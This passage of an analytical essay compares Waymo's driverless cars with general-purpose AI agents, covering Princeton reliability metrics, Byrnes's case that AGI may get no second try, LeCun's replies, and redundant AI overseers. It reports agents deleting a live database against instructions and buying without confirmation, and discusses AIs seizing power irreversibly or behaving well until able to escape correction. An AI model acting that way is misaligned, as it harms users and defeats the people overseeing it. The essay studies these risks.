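Outsiders can follow this story because the law requires companies to report crashes, but IIHS considers the federal data too weak for monitoring a large expansion. Companies don't have to report mileage, and only Waymo does so voluntarily, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes stricter state rules that require data on mileage, system failures and hard braking, and let the department restrict where a company's cars may drive.

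### Where general-purpose agents differ from cars

A general-purpose agent is an AI that takes on whatever task its user gives it, often with access to a browser, files or a company's software. It meets fewer of the conditions than a driverless taxi does.

| Condition | Waymo's cars | General-purpose agents |
|---|---|---|
| Most failures are survivable | Mostly true on city streets | True so far, but it depends on what users let the agent control |
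| People notice and explain failures | Sensors record crashes, and companies must report them | Some failures stay hidden for months |
| The design is stable | Partly, although updates can add faults | No, because developers keep replacing whole models |
| There are many copies | Thousands of cars | Far more, with shared faults |
| Tests resemble use | Yes on mapped city streets, less so at freeway closures | Often not, because users keep inventing tasks |

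The consequences of an agent's mistake depend heavily on its permissions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database against instructions, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Neither mistake threatened anyone's life. An agent with the same weakness could do much worse if somebody gave it control of a chemical plant, and its developer might never know about it.

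Failures are also harder to notice. A wrong refund looks much like a correct one, whereas a car in a closed lane is visibly in the wrong place. Anthropic took about seven months to find the earliest of its four break-ins, even though it had kept the transcripts.

### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Developers usually report an agent's accuracy, the share of test tasks it completes. Rabanser, Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their colleagues at Princeton University argue that this omits most of what an engineer wants to know. They reviewed practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries, and derived twelve metrics in four groups.

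| Group | What the metrics measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs reach the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, use them in the same order and cost the same | Outcomes still vary a good deal |
| Robustness (3) | Whether accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Good for tools and formats, uneven for rewording |
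| Predictability (3) | Whether confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score combining both | Confidence matches success better in recent models, but often fails to single out the failures |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a constraint, and how badly | The newest models break fewer |

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers gave them 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and deliberately made tools fail.

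The outcome consistency metric is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a given task. An agent that always completes the same 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 10 scores 1, while an agent with a 90 percent chance of completing each task scores 0.64. Both have the same accuracy, but users of the first agent can learn which ten tasks not to give it. The second agent can fail on any task, and it will complete a given task five times in a row only 59 percent of the time.

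Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose a lot, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on customer service tasks and almost absent on the GAIA benchmark. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model can attempt a task in more ways. This is some evidence against LeCun's claim that a better machine is also a safer one, at least if "better" means more capable.

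His claim does hold as accuracy approaches 100 percent, because high enough accuracy guarantees consistency. An agent that completes every task 99 percent of the time must score at least 0.96 for consistency. The newest models also broke constraints much less often, which is the result most directly relevant to harm.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* leaves safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. The safety score is 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity. An agent that commits a violation of the worst kind in 1 percent of tasks still scores 0.99, but at 10,000 tasks a day it would commit 100 of them daily. "Safety" here also means only that the agent avoids severe errors, so the score leaves out most of what Leveson would examine.

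The tests also have limits. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each. Another AI model judged the violations. They could use only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the rest, such as wrong answer keys. Models released since mid-2026 may do better. Still, all three companies' models improved slowly, so one developer's mistake is unlikely to be the cause.

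### Byrnes on tasks that nobody can specify

All twelve metrics depend on somebody knowing what the agent should have done. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), doubts that this will remain true. By AGI he means AI that can do the work of a highly capable person, including work nobody has done before. He argues this in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, partly in answer to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had criticised safety researchers for rejecting the practices of other engineering fields. Achiam wanted hundreds of pages of specification, with acceptable error tolerances.

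From 2015 to 2021 Byrnes worked, mainly on early designs, at an engineering firm that built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and instruments for spacecraft. His colleagues knew exactly what a sensor had to do: report a certain quantity every few milliseconds, within stated limits on noise and drift, across a stated range of conditions. They could predict its performance from the tolerances of its parts, and they designed tests that produced plenty of measurements to compare with the prediction. A mismatch showed them something they had overlooked.

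He then imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994, nobody could have written a specification for Amazon's cloud-computing business, because that kind of business did not exist. An AI founder would be valuable because it could find such businesses itself. So nobody could say in advance what it should be doing at a given time, and it might act too fast for people to judge its decisions afterwards.

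Several commenters on the essay reply that engineers need only specify what the founder must not do, and one recommends Leveson's STAMP for this. Byrnes answers that a capable AI that follows the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it follows the spirit, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages. In either case, he thinks nobody knows how to show that the AI will comply.

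This is a strong argument against relying on a long document, but it goes too far when applied to specifying limits. A rule that an agent may not spend more than $10,000 without a person's approval has few loopholes if the bank enforces it. Analysts using Leveson's method look for constraints like this, which something outside the agent can impose. But these constraints cover only the harms that analysts have thought of, and an AI that invents new kinds of business will also create new kinds of harm.

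### Reliability, robustness and the last step

Byrnes also distinguishes reliability, which is how well something performs under stated conditions, from robustness, which is how well it performs when those conditions change. A car might work 99.99 percent of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but almost always fail at high speed in cold rain. He thinks language models are like this. Developers may be able to make them very reliable at a particular job, but nobody has built one that users cannot manipulate into breaking its rules ("jailbreak").

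The Princeton results only partly fit this distinction. Some models did much worse after a change as mild as reworded instructions, yet most performed well when tools failed or data formats changed. Waymo's freeway trouble fits better, since its cars had an excellent record on city streets and then drove into closures on freeways.

When conditions change, engineers can adapt most products by trying them out and fixing them. Byrnes is mainly concerned about a change that allows no second try. He pictures millions of fast, highly capable AGIs around the world inventing technologies and coordinating with one another. At some point they would have their first opportunity to take power irreversibly, and if they took it, nobody could correct the design afterward. No test can safely give them that opportunity, so test conditions must differ from real ones in the respect that matters most.

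He considers the objection that AI will improve gradually, and replies that the speed of improvement makes no difference to this argument. Suppose someone fears that a nuclear bomb of a certain size will ignite the atmosphere. Exploding one a tenth as large, then two tenths, and so on does not remove the danger, because surviving each explosion is reassuring only about bombs of that size.

The bomb example is a good argument against relying on tests that only pass or fail. But physicists can also measure how heat spreads in a small bomb, and could use the measurements to improve their prediction for the large one. Byrnes himself recommends this kind of test. Gradual progress is therefore much more useful if each step improves developers' theory of the next than if they observe only that nothing terrible has happened yet.

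Developing AI in smaller steps lowers the total risk of disaster only if what developers learn at one step lowers the risk of later ones. If developers pass through 20 generations of AI, each with a 1 percent chance of irreversible disaster, the total chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. Splitting the same progress into 40 steps with half the risk each leaves the total almost unchanged.

Byrnes accepts that a first try can succeed. Former colleagues of his built part of the Parker Solar Probe, which flew into the Sun's outer atmosphere. They could test the part for heat and radiation, but not there, and it worked because they understood it deeply. Byrnes thinks AI researchers are nowhere near that level of understanding, and that AI companies have neither the time nor the culture for such work.

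### LeCun's answers

LeCun would first answer that Byrnes jumps from a sandbox to a world full of AI founders. LeCun told Fridman that there would be no such event, and a defender could add that before an AI runs an international company, AIs will manage advertising campaigns, then shops, then small businesses. Each stage would test them under real conditions with limited stakes. If an AI founder tends to cheat suppliers, people will probably find out when it runs a shop. Waymo expanded in similar stages, from Phoenix to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and when its cars failed on freeways, it could withdraw them from the freeways alone.

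LeCun expects the guardrails to be wrong at first and engineers to correct them as faults appear, so he would also reject the choice between a complete specification and none. Law works roughly this way. Legislators never foresee every fraud, but they close loopholes after people exploit them, and most companies stay within tolerable limits. One commenter on Byrnes's essay proposes existing law as the starting point for AI.

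Lastly, LeCun expects that an AI trying to take power would face many well-behaved AI systems, some at least as capable, rather than only human police. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he called the concentration of AI in a few companies' proprietary systems a much bigger danger than everything else. He was mainly worried about who controls information, but less concentration would also strengthen his argument about policing. If thousands of groups build their own AI, the systems that do the policing are less likely to share the fault of the one they police.

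These answers are convincing for faults that appear while the stakes are low. They don't cover a fault that appears only when an AI has the power to escape correction. An AI that would seize power whenever it was likely to succeed might run a shop honestly for years, because dishonesty would gain it little. The disagreement is then about whether behaviour with little power predicts behaviour with a lot of it. Human behaviour is weak evidence that it doesn't always, and there is no comparable record for AI. LeCun would add that machines will not want power unless somebody builds the desire in. If he is right, the problem mostly disappears, but the five conditions give no reason to think so.

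### Building reliable systems from unreliable parts

Another commenter on Byrnes's essay, who worked on large computer networks, offers a more precise version of LeCun's answer about policing. Network engineers routinely build dependable services from machines that break. The commenter suggests that if 99.9 percent of highly capable AIs behave well, people could arrange them so that the rest do little damage, much as sound institutions survive some dishonest employees.

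An airliner can stay up on one working engine, so adding an engine helps, but when AI agents can act alone, a single bad one may be enough to cause harm. If 0.1 percent of agents are bad, a group of 10,000 will contain ten bad ones on average. Redundancy protects people only if a dangerous action requires approval from several agents or people.

Suppose that three AI overseers must approve each dangerous action, and that each misses a harmful one with probability 0.1. If their errors are independent, a harmful action gets through with probability 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. But suppose that a tenth of each overseer's misses come from a weakness that all of them share. The probability is then about

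0.1 × 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1)³ ≈ 0.011,

which is more than ten times worse. Adding seven more overseers would only bring it down to 0.01, because the shared weakness accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk. Aircraft lose several engines at once for the same reason, and so did seven Waymo cars enter one area's closed lanes on the same day. Overseers from different developers would probably share fewer weaknesses, as LeCun's case for many independent systems suggests, though developers often train on similar data.

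Other commenters prefer simpler protection. One would give data centres a power switch that no network can reach, since engineers can understand a switch far better than they can understand an AGI. This is sensible and resembles the separate interlock in the reactor example, but it isn't enough once the AI runs in places that the switch does not control. Another, with experience at large cloud providers, warns that each further step beyond about 99.9 percent reliability takes much more money and development time than the last, so a developer that pursues it may fall behind its competitors.

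### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have a broader reason to expect time for correction. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades, mainly because people adopt new methods much more slowly than they invent them. Organisations have to change how they work, and they do this especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that time to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, instead of relying entirely on a design that never fails.

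Waymo is a good example for those who think AI spreads slowly enough for people to learn from its failures. Google started the project in 2009, driverless public service began in 2020, and in late 2026 the fleet still had fewer than 5,000 cars. Streets, permits and expensive vehicles slowed its growth, so engineers and regulators had years to observe it.

Software agents face fewer of these constraints. A company can give an existing agent new abilities overnight, and customers need no permit to connect it to their email. The Princeton team notes that AI coding assistants spread widely despite their imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews what they produce. Users can stop reviewing the output without telling anyone, and the same error rate then does more harm. Slow adoption therefore depends partly on the choices of regulators and customers, and it worked for Waymo because California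 could take away a permit.

### What the findings mean for the five premises

- **Gradual arrival.** Waymo's slow expansion supports this premise for machines that need roads and permits. The small gains in agents' reliability also suggest that dependable autonomy will take longer than rising accuracy implies. Byrnes's argument leaves the premise standing but makes it less useful, because a gradual approach can still end in a step that allows no correction.
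- **Faults found and corrected at small scale.** The closed lanes and school buses show people finding faults before they killed anyone, which supports LeCun. The repeat incidents weaken the premise, since the first repairs were not enough. It is weaker still for general-purpose agents, whose failures can stay hidden and vary from run to run.
- **Better AI is safer AI, without a separate safety discipline.** Waymo's injury record and the falling number of violations by new models support the first half. The gap between accuracy and reliability counts against it, and California's intervention counts against the second half.
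- **Early errors will not be fatal to humanity.** Every incident up to December 2026 is consistent with this. The support is weak, because none of the systems involved was in a position to do irreversible harm on that scale. Byrnes's objection concerns later systems that would be.
- **Objective-driven AI gives engineers something controllable to refine.** None of this evidence tests LeCun's design. The school-bus recall offers slight encouragement, since engineers could name the priority that was wrong and change it. The violations that followed suggest that finding the wrong priority may be easier than getting the new one right.
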